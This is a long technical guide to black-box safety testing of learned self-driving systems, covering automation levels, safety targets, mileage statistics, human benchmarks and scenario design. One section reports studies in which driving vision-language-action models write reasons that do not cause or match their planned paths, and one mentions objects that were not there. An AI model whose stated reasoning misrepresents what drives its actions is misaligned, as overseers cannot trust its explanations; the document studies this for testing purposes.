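# How to Test a Learned Self-Driving System Before Deployment When Its Internal Logic Is Unknown

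## What is being tested, and why reading the code does not settle its safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without human supervision, within a stated operational design domain (ODD). The ODD specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix and San Francisco are the best-known examples of an ADS. Neural networks now perform much of the driving task in such systems, and nobody can tell from inspecting a network why it produced a particular steering or braking command. Testers therefore rely on black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, including a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global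 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Assistance and automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the vehicle handles either steering or speed. At level 2, it handles both, while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At level 3, the system drives and the human may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, and must stop safely on its own if something goes wrong. Level 5 has no ODD limits. SAE classes levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving.

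The same test result means different things at level 2 and level 3. Suppose a system fails to brake for a stopped truck once in every 1,000 encounters, and an attentive driver catches 99 of 100 such failures. The software and driver together hit a truck once in 100,000 encounters, but the software alone would hit one in every 1,000. A long safe record with a human at the wheel is therefore little evidence of how safe the software is by itself until someone has counted how often the human stepped in.

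### Modular and end-to-end designs

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and divided the systems they test into two designs. In a modular system, a perception part turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects ("pedestrian, 24 m ahead, walking left"), a planning part turns the list into a path, and a control part turns the path into steering and braking. Each of these separate parts may be a trained network or hand-written code. In an end-to-end system, one trained network, or several trained jointly, maps sensor data to a planned path or control commands.

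A modular design lets the tester check the output of individual parts. If a pedestrian stood 24 m away but the object list put her at 31 m, the tester knows which part made the error. An end-to-end system may not have an object list to check.

A vehicle may behave badly even when a tester can check every part. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that brakes hard for a good reason and causes the car behind to hit it, though every component may have worked.

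### Why code review and unit tests fall short

In conventional safety engineering, a reviewer traces each requirement to the code that implements it. For example, if the vehicle must yield to a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the reviewer finds the lines that make it yield, and a unit test gives those lines input representing a pedestrian and checks for a braking command. This tracing fails for a trained network because no line of its code implements yielding. The source code consists of layers of generic multiplication and addition, and the same code could run a network that yields or one that does not. The difference lies in the weights, the numbers set during training, and a current driving model can have billions of them.

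Nobody has a complete statement of the requirement either. The rule "yield to a pedestrian on a crosswalk" leaves unclear what the vehicle should do when a person stands at the kerb reading a phone or waves the car through. Developers train networks on examples partly because they cannot write out all of these cases.

The two main automotive safety standards address different sources of hazard. ISO 26262, the older one, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that are free of such faults. A vehicle may misperceive its surroundings, cope poorly with variations in sensor input, or make an unexpected decision, and according to the standard, these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard also covers what ISO calls "insufficiencies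 of specification", the formal term for the kerb problem.

A small change in the input can also alter a trained network's output. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among known weaknesses of learned components. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined a driving model under sensor noise and found that the tolerable amount of noise depended on the scenario. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. Average error was also a poor measure of risk, because two disturbances with the same mean effect on the path can differ in risk if one causes mostly mild deviations and the other mostly severe ones.

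This undermines the usual value of unit tests, which is that their results also cover cases nobody ran. Suppose a system brakes in time when a car cuts in 12 m ahead. A tester would like to skip the 20 m cut-in because, all else being equal, it is easier. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, say this is justified if the system has "rationality", meaning that passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. They pair it with "determinacy", meaning that passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. The result does not settle whether commercial systems do better, but a tester who wants to skip the 20 m case now has to show that, for the system under test, passing at 12 m implies passing at 20 m.

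Code review cannot establish that a vehicle will drive safely with its learned weights, but it is still useful. Reviewers can find a timing error in the link to the brakes or a fault in a hand-written emergency stop, and they can confirm that the vehicle runs the version of the weights that the testers approved.

### What a black-box tester can observe

Li and colleagues describe a test in terms that require nothing from inside the system. The tester supplies the starting state of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test) and the movements of everything around it. The ego vehicle responds with a sequence of its own states, and a checking program compares the combined record with stated rules. A tester can work with:

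- the scene supplied, meaning the road layout, the positions and speeds of other road users, the light and the weather;
- the path driven, with speed, heading and braking at each moment;
- collisions, including any between other vehicles that the ego vehicle provoked;
- margins, such as the smallest gap or the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed (an ego vehicle at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car at 10 m/s, has 20 / 5 = 4 seconds);
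- variation between repeated runs of the same scene.

Testers easily neglect randomness in the model itself. Some driving models generate the path by a partly random process, so identical inputs can give different paths. For example, in 20 runs of one crosswalk scene, a vehicle might stop 2 m short of the pedestrian 18 times and 0.4 m short twice. The two close stops are the important result, but a single run would probably miss them, and the average gap of 1.84 m looks comfortable.

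A tester also learns little from an observation unless the scene required the vehicle to respond. In Li and colleagues' example, the vehicle can pass a green light without changing speed, so a good driver and a reckless one produce the same record.

### Partial views, and why a stated reason may not be the cause

Some systems let testers see a little more than inputs and outputs. A modular system may expose its list of detected objects. If the vehicle hits a cyclist whose position was correct in the list, the tester can start looking at the planner. An end-to-end system may also output such a list, but it may come from a side branch that does not affect the vehicle's path.

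Vision-language-action models are end-to-end systems built on language models. They write a sentence or more of reasoning ("stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk") before they output a path. This reasoning may not be what caused the stop, even though it reads like an explanation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images fixed, edited each model's written reasoning, and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any change of wording might affect the output, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For scale, they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

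In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as far, on average, as blanking the camera input did. Changing what the text said about the driving decision moved it only about 3% as far, so the content had little effect. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, did respond to the content, but even the strongest edit moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the camera input.

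The researchers then left the text unchanged and checked whether it described the path. AutoVLA's reasoning barely influenced the path, but where it specified left or right, the path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did influence the path, yet the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The measure may partly explain Alpamayo-1.5's low figure. Its reasoning often mentions a small "nudge" to one side, and on a bend, a path that follows the road could still end on the other side.

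In another experiment, the researchers edited the images to remove the object named in the reasoning. The new reasoning correctly left out the object, but the planned path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its reasoning was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed roughly the same.

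These tests all used recorded data. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its driving in simulation, where effects can build up. When a car was inserted into the reasoning on an empty road, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds. On another empty route, the model tended to get stuck while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. So the link between reason and action varies by model and by test, and a reason that does drive the action can still be false. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes other systems that produce both the text and the path from shared visual features, with no explicit dependence of the path on the text.

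A model's fluent answers about a scene cannot replace driving tests either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no statistical correlation across 13 models between accuracy on cause-and-effect questions and accuracy of the planned path, though a sample that small could miss one.

A stated reason can still suggest what to test. If the stated reason for a stop is a cyclist, the tester can remove the cyclist from the simulated scene, rerun the scene several times, and check whether the vehicle still stops.

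### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 gives testers a way to describe the purpose of testing. It divides the situations inside the ODD into four areas: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. (The standard uses "hazardous" for "unsafe".) According to Patel and colleagues, the goal is to evaluate and reduce the risk in both unsafe areas.

Known and unknown unsafe scenarios need different work. Suppose a team has run 500 concrete scenarios, each a single runnable test case with every value fixed, and the system failed 30. Those 30 are known and unsafe, so the team can retrain the network, add a safeguard, or restrict the ODD, then run the cases again. If a test vehicle then brakes late on the road for a horse trailer in low sun, a combination nobody had listed, that previously unknown unsafe scenario becomes the 31st known failure. The team is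 better off even though its count of known failures has gone up, which is worth explaining to managers in advance.

A team cannot count unknown unsafe situations directly, but it can track how often new ones turn up. If 10,000 km of driving exposed 20 new kinds of failure and the next 10,000 km exposed five, the number still unknown is probably shrinking, provided the second stretch was as varied as the first. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* states the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones.

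A team whose learned system passes a 12 m cut-in and a 20 m cut-in knows how it handles those two cases. Given the findings on rationality and determinacy, the 16 m case may still be unknown.

### Five places to test

Testers can run a self-driving system on recorded data, in a simulator, on a closed track, on public roads with a supervising driver, or on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Tests on recorded data are normally open-loop, meaning the system's outputs do not change what happens next. If the system steered slightly left and drifted 0.3 m every second, a car on the road would be 1.5 m out of position after five seconds. In the recording, the next frame shows the car where the original driver put it, so the drift never builds up. The other four settings are closed-loop, meaning the system's actions change the scene and what it senses next.

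Li and colleagues rank simulation highest for control, closed courses next and public roads last. The other ratings below are rough ones.

| Setting | Realism | Control | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real sensor data, but nothing reacts to the system | Choice of recordings only | Low once the recordings exist | None |
| Simulation | Depends on the models of sensors, vehicle and traffic | Highest; the tester can repeat a scene exactly | Low per test, high to build | None |
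| Closed track | Real vehicle and sensors, staged traffic | High, for a few moving objects | High per test | Low, mainly to staff |
| Public road, supervised | Real traffic, with a human able to step in | Little beyond route and time of day | High | Moderate; the public relies on the supervisor |
| Public road, driverless | Full | Little beyond route and time of day | High | Highest; nobody at the wheel can step in |

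Most of the methods in the table trade control against realism. A simulator can repeat the same scene of a child running out from behind a van 10,000 times, but whether the results hold on a real street depends on how accurate the simulator is. Testing on public roads avoids that problem, but the scene may never occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposed ways to reduce expensive road testing and finds none that could fully replace it. The proposed UN regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) similarly calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing.

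## Setting the safety target and working out how much driving would prove it

A team has to set its safety target before it can work out how many miles to drive, because the mileage depends on what it wants to prove. "Fewer crashes than humans" and "no crash that a good driver would have avoided" are different targets, and a system can meet one while failing the other.

### Three possible targets

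The most familiar target is a crash rate below the human average. A system has to meet it separately at each severity, because minor crashes vastly outnumber deadly ones and so largely determine the total. Suppose human drivers in a city have 1,000 minor crashes and 2 deadly ones over some distance. A system with 500 minor crashes and 6 deadly ones over the same distance has about half as many crashes in total but three times as many deadly ones, so it would meet a target for total crashes and fail one for deadly crashes.

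A fleet could meet a rate target even if its cars sometimes made blunders such as driving into a parked fire engine in clear daylight, provided they avoided enough of the collisions that distracted humans cause. The human average is also a fairly low standard, since it includes drunk drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, cites figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes.

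A second target is to perform as well as a careful and competent driver. Testers apply it one situation at a time, by asking whether a reference driver (a model of a competent human) would have avoided the collision. The car in the fire engine crash fails this test, because a competent driver would have avoided the crash. But this target permits any collision the reference driver could not have avoided, no matter how often such collisions happen. If every test begins with another road user's mistake, a car that often brakes for shadows could pass every test and still cause more rear-end collisions than a human would.

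The third target is absence of unreasonable risk, which is how current industry and regulatory standards define safety, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The paper, from Waymo, lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a release. One compares predicted crash rates at each severity with a human benchmark, and another compares collision avoidance with a reference driver. Others cover risks outside both comparisons. Under this target, a security hole that lets an attacker interfere with the fleet, or cars that keep stopping where they block traffic, could hold up a release even if the fleet has an excellent crash record.

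The drawback is that nobody can calculate whether a risk is "unreasonable". Favarò and colleagues say the risks from all sources cannot currently be added up into one figure, and they publish no thresholds. Reviewers can therefore release a system with known weaknesses if they judge the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) acceptable, and outsiders have little to check that judgement against. The sensible course is to make the other two targets parts of this one, with numbers written down before testing starts.

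There is also an argument for a lower bar at launch. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an immature system might provoke a backlash and stop the industry. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, similarly weigh small short-term risks against larger long-term gains. The case for early release depends on the fleet learning from its miles, and today's road users would bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. The calculations below use the human rate as the minimum standard.

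### The zero-failure rule

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The expected number in m miles is rm, and the chance of having none is exp(−rm). If a team drives m miles without a crash, it can ask how likely that result would have been for a system that only just misses the target. When the answer is 5% or less, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r. Setting exp(−rm) equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives:

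m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock used a version that treats each mile as a separate trial, which gives practically the same answer for rare events. Their best-known result takes the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. For a target of 3 crashes per million miles, the required distance is 3 / 0.000003, or about 1 million miles, which the same fleet could cover in 17 days.

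Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a rate above r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a 95% probability that the system's rate is below r. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment, made before the test, of how safe the system is likely to be.

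Systems that are safer than the target often fail the zero-crash test. A system twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a crash, since exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22. One ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. A team can plan for this by allowing some crashes and driving farther. For the same 95% confidence, it needs about 4.7/r miles if it allows one crash and 6.3/r if it allows two. For the 3-per-million target, that is 1.6 million and 2.1 million miles.

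The team must set the test distance and the permitted number of crashes in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to restart the count after each crash and report the first million miles without one. A system that averages 3 crashes per million miles will eventually produce such a run, after an average of 6.4 million miles of driving in total.

### Measuring the rate, or showing an improvement

A crash-free record gives only an upper limit on the crash rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a team has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which the 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive.

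Showing that a system is better than humans can take even longer. The distance depends on the gap between the two rates:

m = a × ((1.645 + z) / (h − a))²

Here h is the human rate, a is the system's true rate, and z depends on the chance of success the team wants. With z = 0, a system that is truly 20% safer than humans has a 50% chance of showing the difference after about 5 billion miles. Raising that chance to 80% (z = 0.842) takes more than 11 billion miles. Small improvements are far harder to show because the gap between h and a is squared. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

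Kalra and Paddock give the following distances for more common events as well:

| What the team wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
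| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Test driving can feasibly show a large reduction in common crashes. Suppose humans crash 3 times per million miles and the system crashes half as often. The team could drive 6.5 million miles and pass the system if it has 12 crashes or fewer. A system that crashed as often as humans would average 19.5 crashes over that distance and pass just under 5% of the time. The system that crashes half as often would average about 10 and pass about 80% of the time.

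Test driving before release still can't prove that a system meets a target for the death rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving around the clock could cover 275 million miles in five months, but putting that many cars on public roads is already a deployment.

A short driving test cannot replace the mileage. According to RAND testimony, a test like the one for a human licence could show basic driving skills but could not assess safety performance. A learned system that merges and parks well may still fail in situations the examiner did not test.

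The death rate for human driving has changed little since Kalra and Paddock's calculation. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, the zero-failure distance is 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the same six months, which would make the distance 267 million miles.

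### What the formula assumes

The 3/r rule holds only if the crash rate stays constant, crashes are independent, the software does not change, and the test covers the same mix of roads as the planned service. A mileage total does not show whether any of these conditions is met.

Developers routinely break the assumption that the software stays the same during testing. A million miles spread evenly over ten versions strictly counts as ten tests of 100,000 miles, and a version that crashes 3 times per million miles has a 74% chance of completing its 100,000 miles without a crash. Zhao and colleagues partly defend combining the miles. They argue that, as a first approximation, the overall crash rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes, if a simple, separately verified safety system can stop the car whenever the learned part fails.

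Crashes are not independent when they share a cause. An error in the fleet's map could cause the same crash in five cars on one morning. Similarly, 100 cars driving without a crash through one dry week in the same suburb provide less evidence than the same crash-free miles spread over a year. Fatal crashes are a better unit to count than deaths, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent.

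An unrepresentative mix of roads can distort the test result the most. Suppose a system crashes once per million miles in the suburbs and 9 times per million downtown, and the planned service will split its miles equally between the two. Its crash rate in service will be 5 per million miles, well above a target of 3. If 90% of the test miles are suburban, the rate during the test is only 1.8 per million, and the system has a 17% chance of driving a million miles without a crash. If the test used the same mix of roads as the service, that chance would be under 1%.

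### Adding earlier evidence with conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets the team use what it knew before the road test, which the zero-failure rule ignores. The team starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has a view on every possible rate, so the team has to invent some of the prior's details. With few or no crashes in the data, those details can determine the result.

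Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to self-driving cars, requires a test team to specify much less. The team states an engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and how confident it is, before any road testing, that the system meets the goal. It also states the lowest death rate any vehicle could achieve, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

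If the test produces no deaths, this worst-case prior puts all its weight on two possibilities. Either the system exactly meets its goal, g, or its rate is just above the limit the team wants to prove, p. The result is easiest to follow as odds:

odds after m miles = starting odds × exp((p − g) × m)

A team that is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1. It needs 95%, or 19 to 1, so the miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. With p at the human death rate and g 100 times lower, that takes 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of the 275 million under the zero-failure rule. A team that starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Those two figures are Zhao and colleagues' own, and the same formula gives the other two rows here:

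| Confidence before road testing that the system meets its goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than humans | How much the miles must multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 171 |
| 50% | 273 million | 19 |
| 90% | 69 million | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the conclusion comes entirely from the prior belief. Most of it does in the 90% row too, where 10 million death-free miles raise the team's confidence only from 90% to 90.9%. Anyone reviewing such a claim should ask what the confidence was at zero miles, then repeat the calculation starting from 50%. If the claim holds only with the higher starting confidence, the review should concentrate on the evidence for that starting confidence.

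That evidence has to be strong, because it must support 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, from the record of similar systems, and from simulation. An end-to-end network with no independent backup would have little evidence of the first kind. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

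A death during testing reverses the advantage. The same method then requires the 90% team to drive about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the zero-failure approach, extended to allow one death, would require about 435 million. The increase is so large because, under the worst-case prior, the system is now as safe as any vehicle could be if it is safe at all. A death would then be almost impossible, so a single one counts very heavily against the system.

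With this method, no amount of death-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the team has stated no belief about rates below it. A worst-case prior that is cautious about whether the rate is below a limit can also be too optimistic about the average rate, so a team has to work out the prior separately for each question. How to justify any prior for a self-driving car is still an open problem, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025).

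### Building a fair human benchmark

The calculations so far treat the human rate as a known number, but it can change by a factor of two or more depending on what the tester counts. For example, Google's early test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, or 8.5 per million. Seven were too minor to require a report to California's motor vehicle department, and excluding them leaves four crashes, or 3.1 per million. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock give 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or about 3.8 with an estimate of unreported crashes included. Comparing 8.5 with 1.9 makes the cars look more than four times worse than humans, while comparing 3.1 with 3.8 makes them look slightly better. Neither comparison is fair, because each counts minor crashes on one side only, and four crashes are too few to settle the matter in any case.

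Published comparisons from that period varied even more. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes several based on fewer than 20 crashes, whose results did not agree, and a later one, based on 42 crashes, which estimated that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

Human and fleet crash rates can also use different units, which is a less obvious mismatch. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides about 6.7 million police-reported US crashes a year by 3.2 trillion vehicle miles to get 2.1 crashes per million miles. This counts a collision between two cars once, although the total mileage includes both cars' miles. An operator counts every crash involving one of its cars. If the average crash involved 1.7 vehicles, the comparable human rate would be 3.6 involvements per million miles, and a fleet with 3 per million would be better than average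 instead of worse.

Location matters as well. In NHTSA's estimates for 2025, deaths per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The zero-failure distance would be 637 million miles against the first rate and 188 million against the second. Streets within one city can differ just as much, so testers should weight the human rate by where the automated cars drive. Suppose humans crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs:

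| | Share of miles downtown | Human rate with that mix |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20% | 2.8 per million |
| Automated fleet | 70% | 4.8 per million |

An automated fleet with 3.5 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% higher than the first human figure but 27% lower than the second, which is the fair comparison. The same weighting can also make a fleet that keeps to easy roads compare less favorably with humans.

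The benchmark should also match the type and age of the vehicle being tested. Kalra and Paddock's death rate includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate, so a benchmark for passenger cars should leave them out. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) gives vehicle age as another reason national figures are often not comparable. New cars protect their occupants better than old ones whoever is driving, so comparing a new car with the whole national fleet would make its software look safer than it is.

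The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, so a system 20% safer than the 2021 average would only have matched the average driver of 2025. Kalra and Paddock recommend treating the human rate as an uncertain estimate, which raises the required mileage above the figures in their table.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) shows how to make operators' crash records comparable with those of human drivers. US operators must report crashes far too minor for the police to record, while the human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes. The researchers code the operators' written accounts into the federal crash categories, then restrict both datasets to the same period and driving conditions. Since it is uncertain which of the operators' crashes the police would have recorded, they apply two definitions to bracket the answer.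 They compare types of crash rather than crash rates because few operators provide the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

A team that knows its mileage can calculate its own crash rate under both definitions in the same way. Suppose its cars had 2 crashes per million miles under the narrow definition and 4 under the broad one, and the matched human rate was 3. Whether the system beats human drivers then depends on the definition, and driving more miles will not change that.

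## Building a set of test scenarios

A team can't drive enough miles before release to establish the system's death rate, and most of those miles would be uneventful. Teams therefore test the system in situations they choose. The usefulness of the results depends on how the team chose those situations.

### From a description to a runnable case

A scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "the ego vehicle turns right while a cyclist crosses the street". Menzel and colleagues called this a functional scenario in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), and they kept it in ordinary language so that experts could discuss it. A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. *SceML* (2021) takes the cyclist through all three:

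| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a bike crosses |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, ego speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bike speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, ego speed 1.3 m/s, bike speed 1.0 m/s |

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that even a concrete scenario doesn't determine the outcome, because it doesn't specify what the ego vehicle will do. In a black-box test this affects the inputs too, since the tester can set the bike's speed but not the ego vehicle's. The tester can work around this by measuring how fast the system drives on an empty road and timing the bike accordingly.

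### How quickly the cases multiply

The number of concrete scenarios depends on the number of parameters, the width of their ranges and the step size, according to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023). With steps of 0.1, the cyclist example has 11 lane widths, 11 ego speeds and 5 bike speeds, or 605 cases. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the total to 3,969 (21 × 21 × 9).

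Extra parameters do far more damage than finer steps. If each parameter takes 10 values and each simulated run lasts 10 seconds, one simulator needs the following time to run every combination once:

| Parameters | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days |
| 8 | 100 million | 32 years |

A thousand simulators would finish the cases in the last row in 12 days, but two more parameters would raise that to more than three years. Teams therefore shorten the list. They can drop a parameter that hardly affects the outcome, or merge two into one, as when only the difference between two cars' speeds matters. They can also test just enough cases to cover every pair of values, which for eight parameters takes hundreds of cases instead of 100 million. This smaller set could miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, such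 as low sun, a wet road and a horse trailer.

### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records supply situations that have already hurt people. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert crash reports from California's motor vehicle department into 33 runnable scenarios, then altered movements, paths, physical attributes and weather to produce 4,373 scenario files of 1,519 types. In simulation, these exposed 1,788 unexpected behaviours in Autoware, an open-source ADS. Each altered scenario added one element to its parent, so a developer could compare the two to see which element triggered the behaviour.

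Crash records alone don't provide the right mix of test scenarios. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers reports from September 2014 to March 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car rear-ending an automated one, and in 60% of cases the relative speed was under 10 mph. A test set copied from those reports would contain many minor rear-end collisions, very few children running into the road, and no situations that have yet to cause a crash.

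Driving logs show what traffic normally does, and how often. *The ConScenD Dataset*, for example, consists of concrete scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, chosen to follow UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Logs contain few of the difficult cases that testers most need. In a log of 10,000 cut-ins, the hardest 1% is only 100 cases. Logs also record how people reacted to a human driver, and an ADS that leaves larger gaps may attract more cut-ins than the log contains.

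In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what could go wrong. Menzel and colleagues proposed functional scenarios partly for this purpose, in the concept phase of ISO 26262. Hazard analysis can identify events that no log or crash report contains, but only if one of the engineers thinks of them, and it doesn't show how often they happen.

Traffic law and vehicle regulations provide a minimum list of scenarios that a regulator is likely to accept. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a carmaker that derived its logical scenarios for automated lane keeping from a UN regulation. But many crashes begin when somebody breaks the law. Li and colleagues test only situations in which the other vehicles obey the rules, and they would not blame the ego vehicle for hitting a car that ran a stop sign. This is a defensible way to assign fault, but choosing scenarios this way leaves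 out a hazard that good drivers watch for.

A sensible team uses all four. Logs are best for estimating parameter ranges and frequencies, while crash records and hazard analysis are better for finding types of situations to include.

### Writing a scenario down

A team that describes scenarios in its simulator's private format will have to rewrite them when it changes simulator. ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes two common formats under the name OpenSCENARIO. The XML version spells out each action for the simulator to execute. The newer DSL (domain-specific language) version lists conditions that the situation must meet and leaves the rest open. A cut-in would look roughly like this:

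```
scenario traffic.cut_in:
  ego: car
  other: car
  do parallel():
    ego.drive()
    other.drive() with:
      lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
      position([10..20]m, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
      lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
```

The other car starts one lane to the left, 10 to 20 m ahead, and finishes in the ego vehicle's lane. The listing gives no speeds or path. Some authors call this an abstract scenario and place it between the functional and logical levels.

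Software then has to find movements that fit the scenario description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that meets the conditions, a motion planner turns the sequence into drivable paths, and a monitor checks the recorded run against the original description.

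That last check is easy to get wrong when one of the cars is the system under test. In the listing, the 10 to 20 m condition applies only at the start. If it also applied at the end, a system that braked early and dropped back to 25 m would violate it, and the monitor would discard a run in which the system drove well.

### A cut-in test from start to finish

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published results from their Behavioral Competency Test, which is somewhat like a human driving test. They ran it in simulation on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. The cut-in part of the test shows each step of their work.

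They first reduced the scenario to two parameters: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. They had the other car hold a constant speed, follow a fixed curve into the lane and not react to the ego vehicle, so that two parameters were enough. They started Autoware at 8.3 m/s because it drove at that speed on an empty road.

Next they took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public set of driving recordings, to see which combinations occur in traffic. They then graded every combination by the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. Ignoring reaction time, simple physics gives a good idea of the amount:

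braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the five risk levels work out as follows:

| Risk level | Braking needed | Example gap | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | 40 m (0.2 m/s²) | Left out |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 8 m (1.0) | Sampled |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 3 m (2.7) | Sampled |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1.5 m (5.3) | Sampled most densely |
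| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | 1 m (8.0) | Left out |

The boundaries between the first four levels are based on recorded braking by human drivers, who braked harder than 1.96 m/s² in about 10% of cases and harder than 4.41 m/s² in about 1%. The top limit is about the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road.

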